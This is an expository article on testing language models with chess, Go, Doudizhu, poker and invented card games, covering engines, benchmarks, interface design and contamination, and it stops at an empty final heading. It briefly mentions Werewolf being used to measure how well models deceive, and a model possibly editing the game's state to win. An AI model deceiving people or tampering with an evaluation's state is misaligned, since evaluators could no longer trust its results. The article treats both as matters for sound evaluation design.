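# Chess, Go and card games as tests of language models as decision agents

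## Games, game engines and language models as players

Large language models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Since 2020 researchers have had such models play chess, Go, the Chinese card game Doudizhu and other games, and they have also trained models on records of play. They are mainly interested in how the models make decisions, because a game requires dozens of choices in a row, each choice limits the later ones, and the final score gives a clear result. Specialised programs beat the world chess champion in 1997 and one of the strongest Go players in 2016. Unlike those programs, a language model was not built for the game and receives the board as text.

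### A single turn

Suppose a chess game begins e2e4, e7e5, g1f3, b8c6, d2d4, h7h6. Each item shows the square a piece leaves and the square it lands on. The resulting position is the state. White moves next and has 36 legal moves, one of which takes the bishop from f1 to b5. If White plays it, Black replies, perhaps by capturing the pawn on d4, and White faces a new state with new legal moves. White cannot take the bishop move back. The players get a score only when the game ends in a win, a draw or a loss, perhaps forty moves later.

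A system playing White is a decision agent because it repeatedly observes a situation, picks an action and has to continue from the result. In their textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call the decision maker the "agent" and everything outside it the "environment", so White's environment includes Black.

*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, gives the formal version, the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that a given action leads from one state to another, a reward for each transition, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that weighs later rewards against earlier ones. Chess and Go are simple cases. Each move leads to exactly one next position, the discount factor is 1, and the reward is zero until the end, when it is +1, 0 or −1. A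 policy is a rule that picks an action for every state, and the value of a state is the reward an agent can expect from there if it follows its policy. Learning is hard because the reward comes so late. A player who loses after forty moves can't tell from the score which moves were mistakes.

The state in chess includes slightly more than where the pieces stand. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the mathematician Claude Shannon also counted whose turn it is, whether the kings and rooks have moved (which decides the right to castle), the last move (which can permit a special pawn capture), and the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move (because fifty without either can mean a draw). A description of a position for a language model has to include these facts too.

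### The rules

Chess has two players and 32 pieces on a board of 64 squares. Each of the six kinds of piece moves in its own way and captures by landing on an enemy piece. A player whose king is under attack must end the attack on that move or lose by checkmate. Some games end in a draw, for instance when the player to move has no legal move but the king is not under attack. Plaat estimates that a typical position has about 35 legal moves and that play can reach roughly 10^47 positions.

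In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid of 19 by 19 lines, or 9 by 9 for a quick game. Stones never move, but a group with no empty point next to it is removed from the board. Whoever controls more territory at the end wins. A typical position offers about 250 moves, and the game has about 10^170 possible positions. Go has no checkmate to end a game early, and a stone placed in the opening can still influence the board at the end.

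Doudizhu ("fight the landlord") sets one landlord against two farmers, with a 54-card pack that includes two jokers. Each player gets 17 cards. The players bid to be landlord, and the winner picks up the three remaining cards and leads. The leader may play any permitted combination, such as a single card, a pair, a run of five or more cards, or three of a kind with a spare card attached. The next player must beat it with a higher combination of the same kind or pass, and after two passes in a row the last player to put down cards leads again. Four of a kind, called a bomb, beats every ordinary combination, and the pair of jokers beats everything. Suits do not matter. The first player to run out of cards wins, and if that player is a farmer, both farmers win. *DouZero* (Zha, Xie and colleagues, 2021) counts 27,472 possible combinations and shows a single hand with 391 legal plays.

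Poker players bet on cards that their opponents cannot see, and the pot goes to the best hand or to the last player who has not folded. Chinese chess, or xiangqi, is related to chess and is played on a board of nine by ten points, with a river across the middle and a general in place of the king.

### Open boards and hidden cards

Chess, Go and xiangqi are games of perfect information because every player sees the whole state. Doudizhu and poker are games of imperfect information because part of the state is hidden.

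In a game with perfect information and no dice, every position has a right answer, even if nobody can compute it. Shannon, drawing on the founders of game theory, noted that every chess position must be a forced win for White, a forced win for Black or a draw with correct play on both sides. In a game with hidden cards, the best play given everything the player could see can still lose to an unlucky deal.

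In game theory, an information set is all the situations that look the same to the player whose turn it is. Zha and colleagues cite estimates that such a set contains about 10^4 situations on average in no-limit Texas Hold'em poker and up to 10^23 in Doudizhu. A Doudizhu player can work out by subtraction which cards the other two hold between them, but has to infer who holds which. The farmers also have to cooperate without showing each other their hands. A farmer with a hopeless hand may still win by leading a low single card that lets the partner play their last card.

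### How an engine picks a move

An engine is a program built to play one game strongly. Stockfish and Leela play chess, KataGo plays Go and DouZero plays Doudizhu. Most engines for board games combine search, which looks ahead through moves and replies, with evaluation, which assigns a number to each position the search reaches.

Shannon's evaluation function scores each side and subtracts Black's total from White's. A queen counts 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. The king counts 200, so that no other gain can make up for its loss. Each weak pawn takes off half a point, and each legal move available adds a tenth. His search assumes that Black will choose the reply that leaves the evaluation lowest. If White has three moves, and the lowest evaluations after Black's replies are +1, −7 and −6, White should play the move worth +1. This procedure of choosing the move with the highest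 minimum evaluation is called minimax, and it extends to any depth.

A chess program's search cannot extend to the end of the game. With about 30 legal moves a side, one move by White and one by Black give around a thousand possibilities, and forty such pairs give about 10^120. The program therefore stops searching early and uses an evaluation to estimate how the rest of the game would go. Shannon also saw that this estimate is misleading in the middle of an exchange, when one side is briefly a queen ahead, so a program should follow the captures through before evaluating the position.

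Later chess programs kept this design and added pruning, which skips branches that cannot change the choice. Deep Blue, the IBM machine of 1997, evaluated 200 million positions per second and usually looked six to eight plies ahead (a ply is one move by one player). *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a different method, used by DeepMind's program AlphaZero. A neural network takes the position as input and returns a probability for each move and an estimate *v* of the final result. The search then simulates many lines of play. In each, it favours moves that the network rates as probable, that have led to good estimates so far, and that it has not yet tried often. AlphaZero then prefers the move that the simulations visited most.

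The network starts with random weights and learns by playing against itself. After each game, training adjusts the network to reduce (*z* − *v*)² − **π**·log **p**, plus a small penalty on large weights. *z* is the actual result, *v* is the network's estimate of it, **p** is the network's move probabilities and **π** is the probabilities produced by the search. The first term pulls the estimate towards the actual result, and the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those from the search. In a 100-game match at a minute per move, AlphaZero beat the 2016 version of Stockfish 28 times and drew the other 72 games. It examined 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

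An engine can also play without search. For each legal play, the network in DouZero, a program for the card game Doudizhu, estimates how the game will turn out, and the program makes the play with the highest estimate. Zha and colleagues trained it from scratch on one server with four graphics processors. The program played whole games against itself, and the network learned to predict each game's result from every decision in it. Within days it outplayed earlier Doudizhu programs, and it ranked first among 344 programs on a public leaderboard.

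### How a language model picks a move

A language model splits text into short pieces, called tokens, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. One token is added to the end of the text and the process repeats, with no separate search or evaluation function. In *Playing chess with large language models*, Carlini (2023) had such a model play chess by giving it the opening lines of a game record: two famous players' names, their ratings, and the first move, "1. e4". The model continued with "e5", a standard reply. For the next turn, it received the whole record again, one move longer.

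Predicting a likely continuation tends to produce a sensible move because most published games are decent. But a likely move can also be a bad one. When Carlini tried a joke opening in which White brings out the king on the second move, a terrible idea, the model brought out Black's king as well, whereas an engine would have exploited White's mistake. He supposes that people who play this opening are rarely serious and that their opponents tend to do the same.

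Even choosing a legal move requires a language model to work out the state of the game. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with the six-move opening given above. From those six strings, a model has to infer that it is White's turn, where every piece now stands, which white pieces can move, and where the chosen piece may go. An engine generates its candidate moves from the rules, so it never proposes an illegal one, but a language model can write any text. Current models can also read a description of the board and write out their reasoning before naming a move, but other software still has to check the move against the rules.

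### Why researchers use games

Shannon thought chess was the ideal starting point for work on machines that exercise something like judgement. Its moves and goal are sharply defined, it is neither trivial nor hopelessly hard, and people generally believe that playing it well requires thinking.

Exact rules also make errors easy to diagnose. Toshniwal and colleagues show a model the opening above followed by "f1", the square of White's bishop, and check which square it writes next. The answer g1 suggests the model has lost track of which piece is on f1, since a bishop can't move that way. The answer g2 suggests it has missed the pawn already there. Ordinary English text offers no comparable test of whether a model has followed the situation.

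Engines supply opponents of almost any strength. Silver and colleagues plotted playing strength against thinking time, so a researcher who wants a weaker opponent can give the engine less time. Elo ratings provide a common scale for strength. Games also produce new situations easily. *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests models on scenarios from game theory, such as auctions, and varies the settings because, it argues, fixed, classical ones may already be in a model's training data. Games also require looking ahead. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) chose them for *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* partly because language models at the time could not reliably play even tic-tac-toe.

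Plaat points out that Deep Blue and AlphaGo were not clever outside their games, though people who see a machine do something that would take a very clever human tend to assume it will be clever elsewhere too. Language models, by contrast, already handle many tasks, but it is unclear how far that breadth carries over to a long game with strict rules.

### From Shannon to the first language-model games

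Shannon's paper proposed a design for a chess program without implementing it. Alan Turing also wrote a chess program, but his computer could not run it, so in 1952 he carried out its instructions by hand, taking about half an hour a move. In the 1950s, Arthur Samuel's checkers program learned by adjusting its own evaluation of positions. By 1992, Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon had reached world-class backgammon largely through self-play. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by 3½ to 2½.

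Computers took longer to master Go than chess because nobody found a quick formula for territory that worked as well as counting pieces does in chess. Programs improved after 2006 with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples lines of play instead of trying them all. DeepMind combined it with neural networks in AlphaGo, which defeated Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul in March 2016. One of its moves was so unusual that commentators thought it was a mistake. In December 2017, DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone.

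An early account of a language model playing chess was Scott Alexander's January 2020 blog post *A Very Unlikely Chess Game*, on Slate Star Codex. Alexander described a game he had won against GPT-2, a text generator from OpenAI that the programmer Shawn Presser had trained on records of chess games. GPT-2 played the opening respectably and then lost its queen. Alexander's clumsy moves happened to resemble a standard opening, and GPT-2 made the standard reply, which put its queen where he could take it.

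In the summer of 2020, David Noever, Matthew Ciolino and Josh Kalin trained GPT-2 further on professional Go games for *The Go Transformer*, then on 2.8 million chess games for *The Chess Transformer*. The chess model produced recognisable openings and games of normal length, but about 10% of its moves were illegal, and a filter had to remove them when people played against it. Plausible-looking games are weak evidence of skill, and Noever and his colleagues acknowledged that the model might merely have memorised sequences. In a cleaner experiment in 2021, Toshniwal and colleagues trained a model of GPT-2's design on 200,000 chess games and no other data. They found that it could locate the pieces and predict legal moves with high accuracy.

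In September 2023 Carlini reported that OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which was not designed for chess, played at roughly the level of a skilled human and had made no illegal moves in at least a few thousand. GPT-4, the stronger model in most respects, could not get through a full game against him without making several illegal moves.

Results like these have led researchers to use games to test how well a model decides and where it fails, to train models on game data so that they decide better, and to check whether such training also helps with tasks unrelated to the game. In *Empowering LLMs in Decision Games through Algorithmic Data Synthesis*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) attempt all three with Doudizhu and Go.

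## Choosing the game and the starting position

The choice of game determines much of what a test can measure. Chess can't test how well a model reasons about hidden information, because both players see the whole board. A hand of poker can, but it often ends after four decisions, so it can't test how well the model plans over fifty.

Besides chess, Go, Doudizhu and poker, researchers have tested language models on several less familiar games. GuanDan is a Chinese card game similar to Doudizhu, played by two pairs of partners. Riichi mahjong is the Japanese form of mahjong, a tile game in which four players compete separately. In Werewolf, players talk and vote to identify the secret werewolves among them, who lie to stay hidden. Four in a Row is better known as Connect Four. TCG-Bench is a trading-card game invented for testing models in *Cards Against Contamination* (Alrashed, Wang and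 Orabona, 2026). Most of the card-game figures below come from *Can Large Language Models Master Complex Card Games?* (Wang, Bie and colleagues, 2025), which counted the legal options and the steps (single decisions by one player) in thousands of games.

| Game | Players | Hidden information | Luck | Cooperation | Options per turn | Length | Strong engine | Presence in training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
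| Chess | 2 | none | none | none | about 35 | about 80 plies | Stockfish, Leela | very high |
| Go | 2 | none | none | none | about 250; 361 on the empty board | usually over 100 plies | KataGo | high |
| Four in a Row | 2 | none | none | none | at most 7 | at most 42 plies | perfect play known | high |
| Doudizhu | 3 | other hands | the deal | the two farmers | about 10 | 37 steps | DouZero | medium, mostly Chinese |
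| GuanDan | 4 | other hands | the deal | partners | about 49 | 311 steps over several rounds | DanZero | low, mostly Chinese |
| Riichi mahjong | 4 | other hands, undrawn tiles | deal and draws | none | about 9 | 657 steps over several rounds | Mortal | medium |
| No-limit Texas Hold'em | 2 | opponent's cards, cards to come | the deal | none | about 4 with restricted bet sizes | about 4 steps a hand | GTO Wizard AI | high |
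| Werewolf | several | other players' roles | the roles | teams | free speech and votes | several rounds | none | medium |
| TCG-Bench | 2 | opponent's hand | the draw | none | about 3.5 | about 12 turns | none | rules public, cards private |

The last column is guesswork, because companies rarely publish what they train on. Wang, Bie and colleagues may have seen an effect of training data in Doudizhu, where three models from Chinese developers won 32% to 35% of their games against a simple rule-based program, while OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini won 18% and 20%. They suggest that the game's popularity in China explains the gap, but DeepSeek-R1, also from a Chinese developer, won only 18.5%.

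The average number of options per turn leaves out a lot about a game. Doudizhu has 27,472 card combinations, but only about ten are legal at a typical step. In Go, nearly every empty point on the 361-point board is a legal move. GuanDan combines many options with a long game. Each player makes about 156 decisions, so a model's small mistakes can add up to a loss.

### Full games, single positions, puzzles and won endgames

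A full game is the closest of these to the work of a decision agent, but its result is the hardest to interpret. A loss may come from a misread board, a poor plan, an illegal move or a late reply. *A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* estimates reliability separately from skill by distinguishing games that ended early through timeouts or repeated invalid moves from games the players finished. It covers 57 models, 30 games and about 38,000 matches. A win is also ambiguous, because a model can write nonsense and still pick the right move. *GAMEBoT* (2024), a set of eight games, therefore uses rule-based programs to check the model's intermediate answers as well as the result.

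Testing a model on a single position removes most of the doubt about why it failed. In one test from *ChessArena* (2025), the model receives a chess position and a square, and must name the piece there and list its legal moves. A wrong name means that the model misread the board, while a right name with wrong moves suggests a problem with the rules. In some questions the square is empty or holds a piece whose turn it isn't, so the right answer is that there are no legal moves. The test doesn't show whether a model can recover from its own mistakes.

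Puzzles are single positions with a known solution. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (2026) uses 200 endgame puzzles from the public database of the chess site Lichess and records whether each move is legal, whether it matches the solution, and how much it changes the evaluation of the chess engine Stockfish. The evaluation is useful because a move can differ from the solution and still be good. Puzzles are easier than game positions in one respect, since the player knows there is something to find. Anyone can download the Lichess puzzles with their solutions, so a model may have been trained on them.

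A tester can also start the model in a winning endgame and have it play on against an engine. If the model fails to win, the cause can't be the opening, bad luck or a lost position. In chess, the tester can even find the move that lost the win, because complete tables give the correct result for every position with seven pieces or fewer. However, such a test covers only the last phase of the game. Testers also vary the starting position from familiar to random to see how much a model relies on recall.

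The cost of testing varies widely with the game, the number of moves and the model. Google DeepMind and Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions, run Game Arena, where language models play each other. Their account of it, *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, November 2026), reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon costs about 16 cents per chess move. At that rate, 200 one-move puzzles cost $32, a 40-move game costs more than $6, and the 40 games that Game Arena allows for each pair of models cost about $255 for Carbon's side alone. OpenAI's small GPT-6 Luna would play the 40-move game for nine cents. Poker matches, which last 100 hands, made up 20% of Game Arena's matches but 72.5% of the $1.4 million that the ten games cost.

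The starting position can also favour one player. In Four in a Row, the first player can force a win. In Dark Hex, where players try to connect two sides of a board without seeing each other's stones, the first player won 61.6% of 2,424 games. Game Arena therefore has each pair of models play each random starting position twice, swapping seats for the second game.

### Why Game Arena added poker and Werewolf

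Game Arena opened in August 2025 with chess. Google's launch post, *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, criticizes ordinary benchmarks because models may remember the answers and because a benchmark can't distinguish between models once they all score near 100%. Letting people vote on answers avoids both problems, but the results then depend on the voters' tastes. Games can be scored without judges, and they get harder as the opponents improve. Google planned to add Go and poker next.

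Game Arena added poker and Werewolf on 2 February 2026. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026), a post by a Google DeepMind product manager, explained that people making decisions outside chess seldom have all the relevant information. Poker adds calculated risk, since a model has to infer the other player's cards, adapt to that player's style and cope with the luck of the deal. Werewolf, the platform's first team game and the first that models play entirely in ordinary language, requires them to persuade, negotiate and notice when a player's claims don't fit their votes.

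Kelly's other reason for choosing Werewolf is safety. The same model sometimes plays a villager, who must detect lies, and sometimes a werewolf, who must tell them. Researchers can therefore measure how well it spots manipulation and how well it deceives without anyone getting hurt. This is a sensible use of a game, though a model that lies well in Werewolf may behave quite differently where the rules don't require lying.

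The suite Plomecka and colleagues describe in November has ten games, including poker but not Werewolf or Go. A Codenames-like game of word clues now tests language, and a bargaining game tests negotiation. To check the coverage, 15 researchers who had not worked on the paper rated how much each game relies on each of six abilities, from search and planning to language. They agreed fairly well, but skipped games they didn't know, and some games got only three ratings.

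The mix of games can change which model looks stronger. In the first release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same overall rating, 247 and 243. Sol had won their matchups at chess, poker and bargaining, and Opus 5 had won at every other board game. Sol would have looked clearly stronger in a suite with only chess and poker, and Opus 5 would have in one with only checkers and Four in a Row.

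### TCG-Bench: new cards instead of a famous game

Alrashed and colleagues worry about contamination, the presence of test material in training data. They cite estimates that it affects 29% of MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, and more than half of the quiz set TriviaQA. They think the problem is worse for famous games, where dealing a fresh position doesn't help much because the best strategy stays the same and is widely described on the web. They also searched C4, a large public collection of web text used for training, and found Zork and other text adventures that researchers use as tests.

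So the researchers wrote a new game. Each player starts with ten life points and tries to reduce the other's to zero. On each turn a player draws a card, plays one and may attack. Cards called champions stay on the table and fight, spells work once, and tricks take effect when the opponent does something. For example, Counterattack, a trick in the published sample set, blocks a direct attack and takes a life point from the attacker. The rules and the program that runs the game are public, but the 30 cards in the actual test are private, so a model first reads their descriptions as it plays. If the cards leak, the researchers can replace them.

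The opponent sets the difficulty. For each legal move *m*, it plays *k* games to the end with random moves and averages the results:

score(*m*) = (1/*k*) × (outcome 1 + … + outcome *k*)

It then makes the move with the highest score. With *k* = 1 it judges each move by one random game and often blunders. Larger values of *k* make it steadier and stronger. It never sees the model's hand.

Alrashed and colleagues tested 17 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, in at least 42,750 games, normally 600 per model at each level. The models included Qwen3 models with 4 to 235 billion parameters, as well as Llama, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and GPT models. The percentages below are win rates for games played in English, except for the averages, whose language the paper doesn't specify.

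| Random games per move (*k*) | Average of models | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok 3 Mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.8 | 46.0 | 53.4 | 45.0 | 30.2 |
| 2 | 24.3 | 36.6 | 18.2 | 30.4 | 15.4 |
| 5 | 13.1 | 17.2 | 10.2 | 16.4 | 11.1 |
| 10 | 10.7 | 15.0 | – | – | 6.9 |
| 100 | 5.2 | – | – | – | – |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | – | – | – | – |

The difficulty setting works, but the models rank differently at different settings. Grok 3 Mini came first against the weakest opponent but fell behind Llama against the next. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better with its reasoning mode on than off at *k* = 1 (52.4%), but worse at *k* = 5 (11.0%). Larger models did only slightly better, with a correlation of 0.31 between parameter count and results.

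The language results are less reliable. Alrashed and colleagues translated the whole game into Arabic and report that the gap between languages grows with model size, up to 47% for Qwen3 32B at *k* = 5. Their text lists that model at 21.5% in English and 11.2% in Arabic, but their full results list it at 17.5% in both. The results for the 235-billion-parameter model support them better, with 11.1% in English and 6.5% in Arabic. Some of the gap comes from formatting rather than strategy. Qwen3 32B wrote its move in the required format 89% of the time in English and 77% in Arabic, and the program replaced each move it couldn't read with a random one.

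To measure contamination, they trained a small model, SmolLM3-3B, on 2,000 examples of expert play mixed with 8,000 ordinary examples. Its win rate at *k* = 5 rose from 16% to 30%. This shows how easily exposure to a game raises a score, but the model may have learned to play better from the expert examples rather than just reciting them.

Scores may not stay comparable, as hoped, when new cards replace leaked ones. Qwen3 235B won about 33% of its games at *k* = 2 with the private cards and about 19% with the public ones, under the same rules and the same lenient reading of its answers. A new set of cards would need calibrating before its scores could be compared with earlier ones.

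### Signs of a bad choice

The most common sign of a poorly chosen game is that every model fails. In tests by Wang, Bie and colleagues, nine models without special training won at most 2% of rounds at GuanDan against a rule-based program. The same nine won between 9% and 35% at Doudizhu. The GuanDan scores are too low to rank the models, though GuanDan may well be the richer game. TCG-Bench has the same problem at *k* = 1,000, and the solution is to use a weaker opponent.

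Games can also be too easy. In Leduc Hold'em, a kind of poker with six cards, three different models all scored 1.24 after training on game records. Playing models against each other delays this problem but doesn't remove it in a game with a known solution. For example, two perfect players of Four in a Row who played twice and swapped seats would always win one game each, because the first player can force a win.

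Luck is harder to notice, because the models still get different scores. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), who work for a company that sells poker training, had 14 models each play 5,000 hands against the company's own poker program. A good player can lose over thousands of hands through bad cards, so they adjusted each result for luck with a method called AIVAT, which cuts the spread of results to about a third. Because the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of hands, equally precise results without AIVAT would have needed about 50,000 hands per model. The 5,000 hands cost $1,915 for GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting.

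In the adjusted results, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 20.4 big blinds per hundred hands (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets) and Claude Opus 4.5 lost 22.3. The uncertainties, 8.6 and 10.1, are too large to tell which of the two plays better. GPT-4o lost 64.9, about the same as a program that folds whenever it can.

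## Presenting the game to the model

A language model plays a game through an interface made up of software and prompts. The interface determines how a position is written as text, whether the model sees a list of its legal moves, and what happens when it chooses an illegal move. Small changes to the interface can have large effects. In *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin et al., 2025), OpenAI's o4-mini played an opponent that picked its moves at random. It scored 73% when it had to ask for the board and the legal moves, and 97% when the prompt already contained them.

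### From board to text

Suppose a chess game opens e2e4, e7e5, g1f3. Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN), the standard way to write a single chess position, turns the result into one line:

```
rnbqkbnr/pppp1ppp/8/4p3/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKB1R b KQkq - 1 2
```

A drawn board shows the same pieces as a grid:

```
r n b q k b n r
p p p p . p p p
. . . . . . . .
. . . . p . . .
. . . . P . . .
. . . . . N . .
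P P P P . P P P
R N B Q K B . R
```

Capital letters stand for White's pieces and small letters for Black's. In FEN, slashes separate the rows and digits count empty squares, so "pppp1ppp" means four black pawns, an empty square and three more black pawns. The rest of the line gives the other facts that Shannon counted as part of the state. Black is to move (b), both sides may still castle in either direction (KQkq), no en passant capture is available (-), one ply has passed since the last pawn move or capture (1), and the game is on its second move (2). A drawn board omits these facts, so the prompt has to add them.

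A third option is the game record, "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3", in a format called Portable Game Notation (PGN). *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of how language models evaluate chess positions, points out that FEN gives the exact position but no history, while PGN keeps the history but the reader must replay the moves to find where the pieces are.

Reading FEN also takes some work, because the model has to expand the digits into empty squares. *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation* (2026) includes an exercise in which a model converts FEN into a drawn board row by row, so that "3p1np1" becomes "...p.np.". The best format may depend on the model and on whether it gets any training. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025), two small models trained by reinforcement learning did about equally well with FEN, PGN or both. Training gave them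 a chance to get used to the format, which a model tested without further training doesn't get.

Moves also need a notation. The one used so far, as in g1f3, comes from the Universal Chess Interface (UCI). Standard Algebraic Notation (SAN) writes the same move as Nf3, so a reader needs the board to know which knight moved. *ChessQA* (2025), a set of chess questions for language models, uses UCI for this reason. But *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* suggests that models have probably seen far more SAN in training, so the safest interface accepts both.

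A Go board drawn as text takes 361 characters. The ko rule forbids a recapture that would repeat the previous position, and the drawing doesn't show which move this currently rules out. A Doudizhu hand can be a list of integers, such as 3 3 7 11 14 for two threes, a seven, a jack and an ace. The list can leave out suits because they don't affect play. A two outranks an ace but can't be part of a run, so 17 is a better number for it than 15, which would look like the next card after the ace. The prompt also has to include the cards already played and how many each opponent still holds.

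### How LLM CHESS runs a game

LLM CHESS starts a new conversation at every ply, so the model sees none of the earlier moves. The prompt tells the model that it is a professional chess player with the black pieces and offers three actions. The model can call `get_current_board` to see the board drawn in chess symbols, `get_legal_moves` to list the legal moves in UCI notation, and `make_move` to play a move and end its turn.

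A model may take up to ten conversation turns per ply and gets three attempts at a valid action in each turn. If it runs out of either, it loses. A game still going after 100 moves is a draw. After an illegal move, the model receives an error message that includes the position in FEN, which is a fuller description than the drawn board.

Many models lost games by failing to use the interface properly, before their chess skill could matter. Among the 44 models that scored anything against the random opponent, the 29 without built-in reasoning forfeited an average of 71.9% of their games, while the 15 reasoning models forfeited 24.4%. Another 35 models forfeited every game. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku lost 90% of its games by spending ten turns on a ply without making a move.

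Kolasani and colleagues tested which parts of the interface mattered by changing them and playing 30 games against the random opponent with each version. Both models ran at low reasoning effort. Scores are percentages, with a draw counted as half a win.

| Version of the interface | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 61.7 | 73.3 |
| Board always in the prompt | 66.7 | 83.3 |
| Legal moves always in the prompt | 68.3 | 93.3 |
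| Both in the prompt, `make_move` the only action | 71.7 | 96.7 |
| Board drawn with letters | 63.3 | 88.3 |
| Board in FEN | 63.3 | 95.0 |
| Board in FEN, no legal moves available | 36.7 | 86.7 |
| Default plus all previous moves | 75.0 | 76.7 |

With 30 games, turning one loss into a draw raises a score by 1.7 points, and the standard error can reach nine points. Grok's scores for the three kinds of board are therefore indistinguishable. The rise in o4-mini's score from 73% to 97% is probably real, and it suggests that part of the difficulty was in requesting information rather than in playing chess.

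The version without the list of legal moves used FEN, because the default drawing doesn't show castling rights, so its row should be compared with the FEN row. By that comparison, both models did worse without the list, Grok by 27 points and o4-mini by 8. The main text of the paper compares it with the default row instead, which makes o4-mini appear to improve without the list.

Adding the previous moves to the prompt hardly changed o4-mini's score, but its blunders fell from 11.2% of moves to 1.6%. A blunder here is a move that cuts the estimated chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points. The opponent moved at random and so seldom took advantage of blunders, which is why the score reflected little of the improvement.

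### ChessArena's four play modes

In *ChessArena*, models play each other instead of a random opponent. In three of its four modes, the prompt contains the current position in FEN and the last ten moves, because without the moves many games ended in draws by repetition. A list of legal moves is optional.

In Bullet mode the model must answer with only a move, and the interface rejects any reply that contains reasoning. Blitz is for ordinary models, which may reason before they answer, and Standard is for models with built-in reasoning. Blindfold mode shows no board. The model receives the opponent's moves one at a time in a conversation and has to work out where the pieces are.

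The researchers also tested the modes on the same 1,000 positions, with and without a list of legal moves. The table gives the percentage of answers that were legal and the percentage that were among Stockfish's top three moves. A player choosing at random from the legal moves picks one of the top three 14.8% of the time.

| Model | Mode | Legal, with list | Legal, no list | Top three, with list | Top three, no list |
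|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Blitz | 97.5 | 71.6 | 25.9 | 29.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | Bullet | 98.7 | 74.0 | 25.0 | 28.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | Blindfold | 96.8 | 72.7 | 20.1 | 20.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Standard | 100.0 | 82.5 | 32.7 | 23.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Blindfold | 94.7 | 44.6 | 22.7 | 10.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Standard | 99.4 | 85.5 | 37.6 | 40.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Blindfold | 98.7 | 68.7 | 30.4 | 21.5 |
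| o3 | Standard | 99.6 | 98.0 | 58.7 | 62.0 |
| o3 | Blindfold | 98.4 | 86.9 | 46.9 | 43.5 |

When a model is given a list of legal moves, almost every answer is legal even in Blindfold mode, since the model can copy a move without knowing the position. The list also shows where many of the model's own pieces stand, so Blindfold play tests memory properly only without the list.

Models without built-in reasoning often took a shortcut in that setting. In one game, GPT-4.1 moved its bishop from f1 to h3 and then answered h3e6, moving the same piece again. Reasoning models tried to rebuild the board but struggled as games got longer. DeepSeek-R1's legal answers came after 72 conversation turns on average, and its illegal ones after 112. In a separate test on 100 blindfold positions, DeepSeek-R1 wrote out the correct board 5% of the time and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking 1%. When given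 a FEN string, both correctly named the piece on a square in every question.

The evidence on Bullet mode is weaker. In full games with the list, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was rated 1654 in Blitz and 1452 in Bullet, which is below the random player's 1524. GPT-4.1's rating dropped from 1686 in Blitz to 1583 in Bullet, but each of its ratings is uncertain by about 100 points, and on single positions it did just as well without reasoning.

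When they could see the board, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 found slightly more top moves without a list of legal moves than with one. The difference was larger on puzzles, where GPT-4.1 solved 7.2% with the list and 15.9% without it. *ChessArena* suggests that the list leads models to answer without analysing the position. In its example, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B played e4e5 at once with the list. Without it, the model compared several moves and chose the better f1c4, though it also mistook the opening, a Sicilian, for a Scotch Game. DeepSeek-R1 did worse without the list, so testers should run both versions.

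### Retries, time limits and tools

*ChessArena* allows a model five retries after a failed reply and awards the game to the opponent if they all fail. Of its 1,218 games, 31.1% ended because a model couldn't produce a legal move, and 25.2% ended in checkmate.

The number of replies allowed per move can decide who wins. In Standard games without the list, 52.7% of o3's replies failed, nearly all of them because the software couldn't read them. If failures were independent, o3 would fail six times in a row on about 2% of its moves and three times in a row on about 15%. Its chance of forfeiting a 20-move game would then be 35% with six replies allowed and 96% with three. Failures are not independent, since a model can learn from the correction, and o3 forfeited six of its 28 games. Still, with fewer replies allowed, one of the strongest models in the test could have finished near the bottom.

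Time limits cause similar trouble for models that reason at length. LLM CHESS has a ten-minute timeout, and at high reasoning effort o4-mini ran out of time in 8 of 30 games against the second-weakest setting of a chess engine. The paper states that such games count as losses, but its results table has only 22 games for this pairing, the number left after removing the timeouts.

Testers also have to decide which tools a model may use. *AutoHarness* (2026) reports that 78% of the losses by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in Game Arena's chess contest came from illegal moves. To prevent these, it has the model write part of its own interface. In the simplest version, the model's code checks each move and rejects illegal ones. In the most extreme version, the code picks every move without calling the model during play, so the result measures the model's programming. If the model may call Stockfish,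 the result mostly measures Stockfish's strength. Testers must also prevent the model from editing the game's state, because otherwise a win isn't evidence of skill.

### How much the prompt alone can do

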